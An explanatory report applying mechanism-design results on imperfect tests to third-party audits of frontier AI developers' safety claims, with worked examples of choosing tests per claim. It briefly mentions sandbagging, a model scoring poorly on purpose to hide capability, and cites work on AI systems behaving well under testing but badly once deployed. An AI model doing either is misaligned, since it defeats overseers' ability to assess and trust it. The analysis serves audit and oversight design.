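# Auditing AI developers' capability and safety claims with imperfect tests: what mechanism design says

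## What is being audited, and how can it be written as a model?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, someone outside the company checks its claims about its models and safeguards. The developers considered here are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. They know far more about their own systems than any regulator, customer or insurer does, and they usually gain when outsiders believe those systems are safe. An auditor can run tests, but a developer with good safeguards sometimes fails them and one with poor safeguards sometimes passes.

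Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules for people who hold private information and may have reasons to misreport it. One branch deals with tests that are only partly reliable. It has exact results on which test to give to whom, provided the auditor knows how likely each kind of developer is to pass.

### Audits and self-reports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep and secure access to the company's non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. In the paper's terms, verifying means finding out whether a particular claim is true, such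 as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. Evaluating means measuring or describing a system or an organisation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. Mechanism design bears mostly on verification, because verification starts from a claim that may be false.

Little beyond the definition is settled. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology lists proposals for independent audits, private bodies that certify models, a government office that approves systems before release, and assessors who work inside the companies. It also warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI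 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The theory applies to any of these arrangements in which one party makes a claim and another picks the test and acts on the result.

Developers already publish a good deal about their own testing, but Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why outsiders should not rely on it. A company in a hurry to release a product has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the product is safe, and the pressure can reach its safety staff, who may have to narrow their questions or sign off early. Much of the relevant detail is confidential, often for good reason, so readers cannot check it. Companies also choose what to publish, so they can soften bad results or leave them out. Finally, a careless developer can make the same claims as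 a careful one while spending less on safety work, which puts the careful developer at a disadvantage in the market.

Another of their reasons is that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own systems, and an outsider may notice what the staff have missed. Mechanism design assumes that the developer knows the truth and studies how an auditor can get at it, so it is little help when a developer is honestly mistaken about its own model.

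Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and typically tested a system once rather than continuously. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes from a few weeks to a few months, and early pilots have taken place. Audits at the two lower levels can find errors but are less likely to find fraud. The two higher levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, but neither was feasible as of January 2026.

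Mechanism design offers a partial solution to the problem of dishonest developers. The auditor only has to ensure that a developer expects to do no better by lying than by telling the truth, which an unreliable test can sometimes achieve without detecting every lie.

### Three kinds of claim

Developers make claims of at least three kinds, and a test result means something different for each.

Some claims are that a model can do something. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model has reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on OpenAI's own scale. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A successful demonstration is strong evidence for such a claim, because a model that lacked the skill would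 be very unlikely to succeed. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that both models solved a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

Other claims are that a model cannot do something. According to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The evidence for the claim about Sol is a poor score, which is easy to produce on purpose (known as sandbagging).

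The third kind of claim is that the safeguards work. In the same card, OpenAI says it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models. Such a claim covers every attack someone might try, but a test can only sample a few, so some weak safeguards will pass by chance and some strong ones will fail.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what an outside check can add. SecureBio received access on 26 October, about three weeks before the public release, and tested several variants with different safeguards switched on. An early variant without the system-level classifiers, which are filters around the model, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. So on this task the claim about the finished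 product held up, but one of its layers of safeguards was weak until SecureBio reported the problem.

Capability and safeguards need separate tests. The AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards for its network exercise and notes that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment. The example below concerns safeguards, where a developer can easily fake a failure but not a pass. The standard theory makes the same assumption about its tests.

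### The auditor, the developer and the test

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a mechanism-design theory of AI audits. In its set-up, a regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each worth more or less to the provider depending on noisy evidence about its model. Such a menu can attract every compliant provider and keep out all others exactly when the non-compliant distributions of evidence form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that a provider cannot turn two non-compliant models into a compliant service by switching between them at random. However, the regulator does not choose a test after hearing what the provider claims.

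*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) focuses on that choice. Its examples are sellers who check that a buyer is a student, governments that check incomes, and insurers that check claims. It does not discuss AI, and no published work seems to apply its theorem to AI audits. The definitions and theorems come from the paper. This report applies them to developers and safeguards, and that application could be wrong even if the theorems are correct.

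The model has two parties, an auditor (the "principal" in economics) and a developer (the "agent"). The auditor has a decision to make, such as whether to approve a release. The developer has a *type* θ, which describes how capable its AI model is and how good its safeguards are. The developer knows its type, but the auditor knows only how common each type is. The developer makes a *claim*, which is a report of its type and may be false. The auditor has a set of pass–fail tests. For each test τ and type θ, the *pass rate* π(τ|θ) is the probability that a developer of type θ passes test τ if it tries to.

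The developer makes its claim, and the auditor chooses a test based on that claim. The developer sees the test and decides whether to try. Trying does not itself lower its payoff. If it tries, it passes with probability π(τ|θ). If it does not, it fails for certain. The auditor sees whether the developer passed, but not whether it tried, and then makes the decision. The auditor gives only one test, but a battery of exercises can count as a single large test with more than two possible scores. Ball and Kattwinkel extend the model to tests of this kind.

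A *mechanism* is a rule that specifies which test follows each claim and which decision follows each test result. The auditor commits to the rule, which means announcing it in advance and applying it whatever happens.

The strategic party here is the company. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour (2025)* uses game theory to study a related problem, in which the AI system itself may behave well during testing and badly once deployed.

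### Strong, middling and weak safeguards

Suppose a developer has strong (S), middling (M) or weak (W) safeguards. The auditor wants to approve only type S, but all three types want approval. The auditor has two tests. In test A, experts attack the safeguards. Test B is a standard benchmark. The pass rates below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Developer's type | Pass rate on Test A (expert attack) | Pass rate on Test B (benchmark) |
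|---|---|---|
| Strong (S) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Middling (M) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Weak (W) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Suppose approval is worth 1 to every developer and refusal is worth 0. An obvious rule is to give Test A to developers that claim S, approve those that pass, and refuse any developer that claims M or W. An M developer then gets 0 if it claims M, but 0.5 on average if it claims S, because it has a 50% chance of passing. A W developer gets 0 if it claims W and 0.2 on average if it claims S. Every developer therefore claims S, and the auditor learns nothing from the claims.

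The rule is not *incentive compatible*, which would require that no type gain by making a false claim or failing a test on purpose. Suppose claiming M earned permission for a restricted release, which M and W each value at 0.6. M would then prefer to tell the truth, but W, which can expect only 0.2 from claiming S, would claim M and get 0.6 unless that claim had its own test. Any rewarded claim could tempt some type to lie, so the auditor has to check all such claims together.

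An auditor could use many different mechanisms, including ones with several rounds of messages or randomly chosen tests. The *revelation principle*, a result from the 1970s, lets the auditor consider only mechanisms in which the developer reports its type truthfully, because these can achieve anything that other mechanisms can. Ball and Kattwinkel prove a version for tests, in which the developer also tries to pass whatever test it faces.

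The proof has two steps. The first starts with any mechanism and each type's best strategy in it. The auditor can instead ask each developer for its type and give it the treatment that the reported type's best strategy would have brought, so no developer has a reason to misreport. The second step deals with mechanisms that sometimes advise a developer not to try. The auditor asks it to try anyway and treats a pass as a failure, so the developer's outcome is the same as before. The change gives developers no new way to cheat, because every type could already fail every test on purpose.

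In the example, the auditor can replace the faulty rule with one that gives Test A to every developer, whatever it claims, and approves those that pass. Developers then gain nothing by lying. S, M and W win approval with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, as they did when they all claimed S. The principle does not improve the outcome, but it allows an auditor looking for the best rule to consider only truthful ones.

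Under this rule, a developer has no reason to fail a test on purpose, because failing brings only a refusal. Deliberate failure matters when failing could bring a developer something it prefers. Ball and Kattwinkel also consider two milder assumptions. In one, a developer can skip a test, but the auditor sees it do so. In the other, a developer can neither skip a test nor fail one on purpose. Under either assumption, an auditor can achieve everything it can in their main model, and sometimes more.

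Suppose an auditor is deciding which test to give developers that claim S. If 100 developers of each type take Test A, on average 90 strong, 50 middling and 20 weak ones pass. For Test B, the averages are 95, 80 and 60. About 56% of the developers that pass Test A have strong safeguards, compared with about 40% for Test B. But Test A fails ten of the strong developers on average and Test B fails five, so an auditor who considers wrongful refusals very harmful might prefer Test B. The auditor may not have to choose between these advantages, because there may be a way to use Test A that passes strong developers as often as Test B does and still passes middling and weak ones less often.

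The theory that answers this question rests on four assumptions:

- The auditor knows the pass rates. Someone must be able to say that weak safeguards survive the expert attack one time in five. The table simply stipulates it.
- The pass rates are fixed. A developer's type settles its chances, and no amount of preparation for the test changes them. In the SecureBio assessment, by contrast, the developer changed the model's safeguards between one round of testing and the next.
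- Any developer can fail any test on purpose, at no cost, and the auditor cannot tell.
- The auditor keeps to the announced rule. This is harder than it sounds. If the mechanism works, every developer that claims S really is S, so the auditor can infer that one that failed was merely unlucky, and will be tempted to approve it anyway. Once developers expect that, the test deters nobody.

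## Which test should each claim face?

When a developer claims strong safeguards, the auditor in the example must choose between the expert attack (Test A), which strong developers pass 90% of the time, and the benchmark (Test B), which they pass 95% of the time. Ball and Kattwinkel have an exact method for comparing two tests using only their pass rates. The auditor can apply it without knowing how common each type of developer is or how much each type wants approval, and before deciding what will happen to developers that pass or fail.

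The method compares tests for one claim at a time. By the revelation principle, the auditor can consider only rules under which developers tell the truth and try their best. The principle failed in an older model by Green and Laffont (1986), where each type of agent could make only certain reports. It holds in Ball and Kattwinkel's model because every developer can make any claim, and claims are checked only by the test.

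Under a truthful rule, only strong developers take the test for claim S. The test still matters because middling and weak developers consider how they would do on it before deciding what to claim. So the auditor wants a test for claim S that middling and weak developers would do badly on but strong ones would not.

### Swapping one test for another

Suppose the auditor gives Test B to every developer that claims S and approves those that pass. To switch to Test A without making strong developers worse off, the auditor can approve every developer that passes Test A and toss a coin for each one that fails, approving it on heads. Strong developers pass Test A 90% of the time and win the coin toss in half of the remaining 10%, so they are still approved 95% of the time. The table gives each type's chance of approval if it claims S.

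| Developer's type | Test B, approve passes | Test A, approve passes | Test A, approve passes and half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (S) | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Middling (M) | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Weak (W) | 60% | 20% | 60% |

With the coin toss, strong developers do exactly as well as they did on Test B. Weak developers that lie do no better than before, and middling developers that lie do slightly worse. Test A can therefore replace Test B whenever a developer claims S.

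Ball and Kattwinkel's definition generalises the coin toss. Take a claim θ and two tests, τ and ψ. The auditor gives test τ and converts the result into a result on ψ. It counts a pass on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k₁, and it counts a failure on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k₀. Test τ is *more discerning* than ψ for claim θ if some pair of probabilities with k₁ ≥ k₀ meets both of these conditions:

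- The conversion is fair to a developer that claims θ truthfully: π(τ|θ)k₁ + (1 − π(τ|θ))k₀ = π(ψ|θ).
- The conversion is no better than ψ for any other type θ′: π(τ|θ′)k₁ + (1 − π(τ|θ′))k₀ ≤ π(ψ|θ′).

In the example, k₁ = 1 and k₀ = 0.5. The auditor must set k₁ at least as high as k₀, because if failing earned more credit than passing, developers would fail on purpose and their pass rates would no longer predict their results.

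In statistical terms, a failure rejects the hypothesis that the claim is true. Test A with the coin toss and Test B both reject a true claim of S 5% of the time. But Test A with the coin toss rejects false claims at least as often as Test B does, whichever type makes them, so it is uniformly more powerful at the same significance level.

Test B cannot stand in for Test A in the same way. To approve strong developers 90% of the time, the auditor would have to approve about 95% of those that pass Test B and none of those that fail. Middling developers would then be approved 76% of the time and weak ones 57%, compared with 50% and 20% on Test A. Any other fair conversion would approve both groups even more often. Test A is therefore more discerning for claim S.

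The result only just holds, because weak developers get exactly 60% on either test. If they passed the expert attack 21% of the time instead of 20%, the coin toss would bring them to 60.5%, and Test A would no longer count as more discerning than Test B.

### The replacement theorem

Suppose τ is more discerning than ψ for claim θ, and the auditor has an incentive compatible rule that gives ψ to developers claiming θ. Then, by Ball and Kattwinkel's first theorem, there is another incentive compatible rule that gives those developers τ and leads to the same decisions, with the same probabilities, for every type.

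The new rule changes only how the auditor treats a developer that claims θ. That developer now takes test τ. The auditor uses k₁ and k₀ to convert the result into a result on ψ, then decides as it would have under the old rule. Because the conversion is fair, a truthful developer of type θ has the same prospects as before.

Suppose a developer of another type claims θ. If it tries on τ, it gets a converted pass no more often than it would have passed ψ, and it could already have matched that chance by sometimes failing ψ on purpose. If it deliberately fails τ, it gets a converted pass with probability k₀, and because k₀ is no greater than k₁, it could have had the same odds on ψ. The new rule therefore gives the developer no new opportunities, and since it did not gain by lying under the old rule, it does not gain by lying under the new one.

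The coin toss is a step in the proof, and an auditor would seldom want to use it. An auditor that considers wrongful refusals very harmful might still seem to have a reason to prefer Test B. With 100 developers of each type, approving those that pass Test A lets through 90 strong developers and 70 others. Using Test B instead adds five strong developers and 70 others, or 14 wrongful approvals for each wrongful refusal avoided.

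But the auditor could also approve everyone without a test. Compared with Test A, that lets through ten more strong developers and 130 more others, or 13 wrongful approvals for each wrongful refusal avoided. Test B is therefore never the best choice, however the auditor weighs the two harms. An auditor willing to accept 14 wrongful approvals for each wrongful refusal avoided would do better to use no test, and one unwilling to accept 13 should use Test A and refuse every developer that fails.

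Honest developers pass an easier test more often, but that alone is not a reason to use it. If a developer objects that one strong developer in ten fails the expert attack, the auditor can keep the test and change what happens after a failure.

The one exception is that a test honest developers sometimes fail can never replace an informative test they always pass. If strong developers never failed Test B, a single failure would prove that a claim of S was false. To avoid rejecting any strong developers with Test A, the auditor would have to approve every developer that failed it, so the test would deter nobody.

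### A shortcut using ratios

To check the definition, an auditor looks for a suitable k₁ and k₀. Ball and Kattwinkel also give conditions that the auditor can check directly from the table of pass rates. Which condition applies depends on whether the truthful developer does better on τ or on ψ.

If a truthful θ is at least as likely to pass τ as ψ, the auditor compares pass rates. Test τ is more discerning if, for every other type θ′,

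π(τ|θ′) / π(τ|θ) ≤ π(ψ|θ′) / π(ψ|θ).

The conversion then has k₀ = 0 and k₁ = π(ψ|θ) / π(τ|θ).

If a truthful θ is less likely to pass τ, the auditor compares failure rates. Write φ(τ|θ) for the failure rate, 1 − π(τ|θ). Test τ is more discerning if, for every other type θ′,

φ(τ|θ′) / φ(τ|θ) ≥ φ(ψ|θ′) / φ(ψ|θ).

Here k₁ = 1 and k₀ = (π(ψ|θ) − π(τ|θ)) / (1 − π(τ|θ)).

Strong developers are less likely to pass Test A than Test B, so for claim S the auditor compares failure rates. Compared with strong developers, middling ones fail Test A five times as often and Test B four times as often, while weak ones fail both tests eight times as often. Test A meets the condition, and the formula gives k₀ = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, which is the coin toss.

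Meeting the relevant condition is sufficient for a test to be more discerning, but not necessary. In a July 2024 version of the paper, Ball and Kattwinkel give an exact condition, which replaces the ratio r on the left of each inequality with λr + (1 − λ), where λ is a single number between 0 and 1 that must work for every type. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple conditions above and makes the converted result depend on the real one as much as possible. Setting λ = 0 means ignoring the result and approving a fixed share of developers.

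The extra freedom matters when some types are better at the test than the truthful developer and others are worse. The worse types lose most when the result counts heavily, while the better types lose most when it counts for little. This problem does not arise for claim S, because strong developers have the highest pass rate on both tests.

### Middling and weak claims

For claim M, neither test can replace the other. Middling developers pass Test A 50% of the time and Test B 80% of the time. To approve 80% of them using Test A, the auditor would have to approve at least 60% of failures. Weak developers fail Test A often, so this would also help them, and at least 68% of those that claimed M would be approved, compared with 60% using Test B.

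Test B cannot replace Test A either. To match Test A, the auditor would have to lower middling developers' success rate to 50%. The best way to do that is to approve 62.5% of the developers that pass Test B and none that fail, but weak developers would then succeed 37.5% of the time, compared with 20% on Test A.

The reason is that a pass on Test A is better evidence that the claim is true than a pass on Test B, and a failure on Test B is better evidence that it is false than a failure on Test A. Middling developers pass Test A two and a half times as often as weak ones, but pass Test B only a third more often. Weak developers fail Test B twice as often as middling ones, and fail Test A 1.6 times as often.

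The right test for claim M therefore depends on how often the auditor wants middling developers to succeed. In this example, a successful claim of M earns a restricted release, and strong developers are left out because they have a better claim to make. For each success rate the auditor might want for truthful middling developers, the table gives the lowest success rate the auditor can impose on weak developers that claim M.

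| Middling developers succeed | Weak developers succeed, using Test A | Weak developers succeed, using Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 36% | 45% |
| 70% | 52% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 60% |
| 90% | 84% | 80% |

Test A is better for success rates up to about 71%, and Test B is better above that. An auditor can sometimes do better by choosing between the tests at random than by using either one alone.

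A small change to the pass rates shows why the exact condition is useful. Suppose weak developers passed Test B 70% of the time instead of 60%. Test A could then replace Test B for claim M, but only with an odd-looking conversion, such as approving 98% of passes and 62% of failures. Middling developers would be approved 80% of the time, the same as on Test B, strong developers 94.4% (against 95% on Test B) and weak developers 69.2% (against 70%). If the auditor approved every pass and 60% of failures, as the simple formula suggests, strong developers would be approved 96% of the time, more often than on Test B.

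Claim W is easier because the choice of test doesn't matter. Weak developers have the lowest pass rate on both tests, so any other developer can imitate their record by failing on purpose some of the time, and the auditor gains nothing from testing. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that two tests are equally discerning for a claim whenever the claimed type is the least likely to pass each of them. Otherwise, two tests are equally discerning only if every type has the same pass rate on both.

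### One best test for each claim

A test is *most discerning* for a claim if it is more discerning than every other test the auditor has. Ball and Kattwinkel prove in their second theorem that if every claim has such a test, the auditor can assign each claim its most discerning test and still achieve anything it could with a more complicated use of its tests.

The proof applies the replacement theorem repeatedly. It starts with any truthful rule and, for each claim, replaces the tests the rule uses with the most discerning one and converts the results. If the old rule picked among several tests at random, the auditor averages the conversions.

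The theorem holds in every *decision environment*, meaning any set of possible decisions and any values that developers place on them. So if regulators agree on the pass rates and each claim has a most discerning test, they can choose the tests even if they still disagree about whether a failed test should lead to a refusal, a restricted release or a fine, and about how much each would hurt a developer.

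The theorem also has a converse. If an auditor commits to a fixed test for each claim, and one of those tests is not the most discerning for its claim, then in some decision environment the auditor cannot achieve something that its other tests would allow. Ball and Kattwinkel prove this by constructing such an environment, and their construction works for claim M.

Suppose full approval is worth 1 to every developer and refusal is worth 0. Each type values restricted release at its pass rate on Test B: 0.95 for S, 0.80 for M and 0.60 for W. A developer that claims S or W gets a restricted release without a test. One that claims M takes Test B and gets full approval if it passes and refusal if it fails. No type can gain by lying, because its expected payoff is the same whichever claim it makes.

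Suppose the auditor must use Test A for claim M and still wants middling developers to get full approval 80% of the time. As before, the auditor must approve at least 60% of failures. A weak developer can then expect at least 0.68 from claiming M, which is more than the 0.60 it gets by telling the truth, so it will lie.

The values in this example are chosen to make the rule fail. In their February 2019 draft, Ball and Kattwinkel state the converse as a separate result, which is only that *some* set of preferences causes problems. For the decisions an auditor has in mind, a test that is not the most discerning may work just as well.

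The second theorem does not apply to the example as a whole because claim M has no most discerning test. However, a further result in the paper lets the auditor discard a test for a given claim whenever it keeps a more discerning one. The auditor can therefore give Test A to developers that claim S and either test to those that claim W, which leaves only the choice for claim M. Discarding tests this way becomes more useful as the list of tests grows. The auditor need not compare every pair, because if one test is more discerning than a second for some claim, and the second is more discerning than a third, then the first is also more discerning than the third.

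A test is clearly the most discerning for a claim if truthful developers are more likely to pass it than any other test, and developers of every other type are more likely to fail it than any other test. Test A does not meet this standard for claim S, because strong developers do better on Test B, but it is still the more discerning of the two. The ranking also depends on which tests exist, so an auditor that acquires a new test has to compare its tests again. Only a perfect test, which truthful developers always pass and all others always fail, would beat every test that anyone might invent.

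Real evaluations often produce a score, such as the number of attacks that got through. Ball and Kattwinkel extend the definition to such tests by requiring that a better score never convert into a worse one. The replacement theorem still holds, as does the result that a most discerning test for each claim is enough. They do not extend the converse.

The main practical lesson for AI audits is that the auditor should hear a specific claim before picking a test, which requires developers to make specific claims. Brundage and colleagues want detailed transparency requirements for frontier companies partly so that the companies make significant claims worth verifying.

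Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, reach a similar result in a model where the agent chooses the source of evidence, as a lawyer chooses which witness to call without knowing exactly what the witness will say. They too rank sources separately for each type, by asking whether one source's results can be converted into another's without giving any other type a new opportunity. Ball and Kattwinkel note that their own model is a special case of this one. Ranking tests separately for each type therefore does not require that the auditor choose the test.

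### Why a more informative test can be worse

In 1953, David Blackwell published a way to rank experiments by how informative they are. One experiment is more informative than another if adding random noise to its results reproduces the other's results. A decision-maker then does at least as well with the more informative experiment, whatever their goal. This seems to imply that an auditor should use the most informative test.

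For pass–fail tests, the noise is a pair of conversion probabilities like k₁ and k₀. Blackwell's ranking requires the converted pass rate to match exactly for every type, whereas Ball and Kattwinkel's lets other types do worse. Unlike theirs, it also allows k₀ to be larger than k₁, because it doesn't account for deliberate failure.

As a result, a test can be more discerning for a claim without being more informative, as with Tests A and B. To match Test B exactly for strong and middling developers, the auditor would have to approve 98.75% of those that pass Test A and 61.25% of those that fail. Weak developers would then be approved 68.75% of the time, instead of 60% under Test B. No conversion turns Test B into Test A either, so Blackwell's method does not rank the two tests.

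A test can also be just as informative as another but much less useful. For example, strong developers might pass a test 10% of the time, middling ones 50% and weak ones 80%. This is Test A with the labels "pass" and "fail" swapped, and Blackwell's method treats the two as equal. But the new test is useless for claim S, because middling and weak developers can match the strong developers' low pass rate by failing on purpose.

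*Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018) gives an example in which the more informative test is strictly worse. An examiner gains 1 for passing a good agent and loses 1 for passing a bad one. Every agent wants to pass, and any agent can fail a task on purpose.

| Agent | Share of agents | Success at task q | Success at task q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, type 1 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Good, type 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
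| Bad | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Task q is more informative than task q′ in Blackwell's sense. If agents always tried, the examiner would do best to set task q and pass those who failed it, for an average gain of 0.01. But agents who know this rule will all fail on purpose, which reduces the gain to zero. Passing those who succeed at task q gives an average loss of 0.01. The best option is to set task q′ and pass those who succeed, for an average gain of 0.005.

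The problem arises because bad agents are better at task q than one of the good types. Deb and Stewart prove that when good agents are at least as likely as bad ones to succeed at every task, strategic failure does no harm, and the examiner should always use the most informative task if there is one. Their definition of "informative" is weaker than Blackwell's, because the examiner only needs to tell good agents from bad ones.

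If only strong developers count as good, the AI example satisfies Deb and Stewart's condition, and Test A is more informative than Test B by their definition. Their theorem then also implies that the auditor should use Test A, although agents in their main model make no claim before the test. It also implies that an auditor who could run several independent rounds of Test A should approve developers that pass more than a certain number of rounds, in any order. If middling developers also counted as good, Test A would lose its advantage, for the same reason that it cannot replace Test B for claim M.

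This ranking assumes that developers can fail on purpose without the auditor noticing. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that Blackwell's ranking would be the right one if developers could not fail on purpose, or if the auditor could see when they did not try. For claim S, Test A would then no longer be a guaranteed replacement for Test B. The auditor would be no worse off, and it could also use rules that reward failure. But under such a rule a middling developer might welcome Test A's lower pass rate, so some of these rules might work only with Test B.

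### The decision rule and the cost of testing

The theorems help an auditor choose a test, but not decide what to do with the result, which Ball and Kattwinkel treat as a separate problem. Once each claim has its test, the auditor chooses one decision for developers that pass and another for those that fail, aiming for the best outcome that still gives every type of developer a reason to be truthful and to try to pass. This requires information that the auditor didn't need for ranking the tests, including how common each type is and what each decision is worth to everyone involved.

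The theorems also assume that tests are free. An expert attack probably costs more than a benchmark, and the better test may not be worth the extra money. In the earlier example of 300 developers, using Test A instead of Test B prevents 70 wrongful approvals and causes five more wrongful refusals, so there are 65 fewer errors overall. If both kinds of error do equal harm, Test A is worth using only if its extra cost per developer is less than 65/300, or about 22%, of the harm from one error. Ball and Kattwinkel leave the question of how much to invest in better tests to future research.

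Other recent work does include costs. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), agents report how competent they are, and the principal uses the reports to set the probability of checking each agent. Under the paper's main mechanisms, agents do best to report truthfully. These mechanisms balance the amount of checking against bias, the difference between an agent's competence and its expected grade. They assume that a check always reveals the truth, but the paper also gives three mechanisms for checks that make mistakes. The principal decides whom to check but does not choose among different kinds of test.

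*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) studies how long to keep testing. The principal keeps an agent on probation and pays for every unit of time. It chooses how quickly the test produces passes for an agent that works and failures for one that does not, and it can hire or fire the agent at any time. Bad agents' incentives are the main limit on the design. Tests that lead bad agents to slack off still give good agents a clear reason to work hard.

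## When is one fixed test per claim not enough?

When a developer claims middling safeguards, neither the expert attack (Test A) nor the benchmark (Test B) is the best test for every purpose. The same difficulty can arise with tests that make no errors. It already appears in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986), which studies agents that can tell some lies but not others, with no probabilities involved.

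### Lies that are either possible or impossible

In Green and Laffont's model, each type has a fixed list of types it can report, including its own. In *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, Strausz (2017) works through one of their examples, which we can apply to developers with weak, middling or strong safeguards. A weak developer can pass as middling and a middling one can pass as strong, but a weak one cannot pass as strong. Strong developers can only tell the truth. Every developer wants approval, but the auditor wants to approve only the strong and middling ones.

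If the auditor approves anyone who claims M or S, weak developers will claim M. If it approves only those who claim S, middling developers will falsely claim S, but weak ones cannot. The auditor then gets the outcome it wants, but only because middling developers lie. No rule that keeps everyone truthful can achieve the same outcome, so the revelation principle fails.

Strausz repairs the principle by separating the claim from the evidence. A middling developer can truthfully claim M, and the auditor can then ask for the evidence that normally goes with claim S. Ball and Kattwinkel's model already has this separation.

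Green and Laffont also showed that the problem cannot arise under their *nested range condition*, which requires that if one type can pass as a second and the second can pass as a third, then the first can pass as the third directly. The example breaks this condition because weak developers can pass as middling and middling ones as strong, but weak ones cannot pass as strong.

*Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) examines what the condition means in economic settings and suggests that it may be too restrictive. The exact condition also depends on whether payments are possible. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) proposed a version for agents who value money one for one. In *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"*, they accept a correction from Lan Yu, who proved that a slightly weaker condition is the right one.

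In Strausz's example, the auditor only has to change the test for claim M. Sometimes, though, the right test for a claim depends on the auditor's goal. Ball and Kattwinkel adapt an example of this from Green and Laffont. Suppose there are three types of developer and three kinds of attack, and each type's safeguards withstand two of the attacks.

| Developer's type | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
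|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Withstands | Withstands | Fails |
| Type 2 | Fails | Withstands | Withstands |
| Type 3 | Withstands | Fails | Withstands |

To approve only types 1 and 2, the auditor has to use Attack 2. If it used Attack 1 on developers claiming to be type 1, type 3 developers would make that claim and pass. For the same reason, the auditor has to use Attack 3 to approve only types 2 and 3. So a type 2 developer must face Attack 2 in one case and Attack 3 in the other, even though the developer and the attacks are the same.

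### Checking a table of pass rates

Suppose the auditor has assigned a test to each claim. The *authentication rate* α(θ′|θ) is the probability that a developer of type θ passes the test assigned to claim θ′. If every assigned test is the most discerning one for its claim, these rates are all the auditor needs to know about its tests. Some computer scientists take a table of these rates as given. But a table that assigns Attack 1 to claim 1, Attack 2 to claim 2 and Attack 3 to claim 3 doesn't show that type 2 needs different attacks for different purposes.

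Ball and Kattwinkel give a way to detect this problem from the table itself. It has a side condition, which is that for any two types θ and θ′,

α(θ|θ) ≥ α(θ′|θ) and α(θ|θ) ≥ α(θ|θ′).

In words, a developer must be at least as likely to pass its own test as it is to pass anyone else's, and at least as likely to pass its own test as anyone else is. If so, each assigned test is the most discerning of the assigned tests for its claim exactly when, for all types θ1, θ2 and θ3,

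α(θ3|θ2)α(θ2|θ1) ≤ α(θ3|θ1)α(θ2|θ2).

The inequality comes from using θ2's test to imitate the test for θ3 when a developer claims θ2. The auditor can refuse every developer that fails and approve a fraction α(θ3|θ2)/α(θ2|θ2) of those that pass. A truthful θ2 developer is then approved exactly as often as it would pass the test for θ3. A θ1 developer that claims θ2 is approved with probability α(θ2|θ1) times that fraction. This probability must not exceed α(θ3|θ1), its chance of passing the test for θ3. Multiplying both sides by α(θ2|θ2) gives the inequality.

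For example, suppose truthful developers always pass, θ1 passes as θ2 half the time, and θ2 passes as θ3 half the time. One fixed test per claim is then enough only if θ1 passes as θ3 at least a quarter of the time. If θ1 passed as θ3 only 10% of the time, the θ3 test would sometimes work better for developers that claim θ2. An auditor willing to approve only half of the truthful ones could use the θ3 test and let through 10% of the θ1 developers that lie. Using θ2's own test and approving half of those that pass would let through 25%.

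The nested range condition is the special case in which every rate is 0 or 1 and truthful developers always pass. The left side is then 1 only if θ1 can pass as θ2 and θ2 can pass as θ3, in which case θ1 must also be able to pass as θ3. The three attacks violate this condition because type 1 passes the test for claim 2 and type 2 passes the test for claim 3, but type 1 fails the test for claim 3.

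The side condition suits claims about *which* type a developer is, rather than how good it is. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, each type holds its own distinct document, and the auditor's system misses a wrong document with some fixed probability. Truthful agents always pass and every liar has the same small chance of passing, so the condition holds.

The example with strong, middling and weak safeguards does not meet the side condition, because strong developers do better than middling ones on any test the auditor gives to developers that claim M. The same will be true of most safety tests, since better safeguards should improve a developer's results on all of them. For claims of this kind, the auditor has to compare the tests using the full definition.

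### Choosing the test by lottery

When no single test is best for a claim, the auditor can pick a test at random. Ball and Kattwinkel show in an appendix that this can work when every fixed choice fails. In the earlier example with three attacks, suppose full release is worth 1 to every developer, restricted release 0.6 and refusal 0. The auditor wants to give full release to type 1 and restricted release to types 2 and 3.

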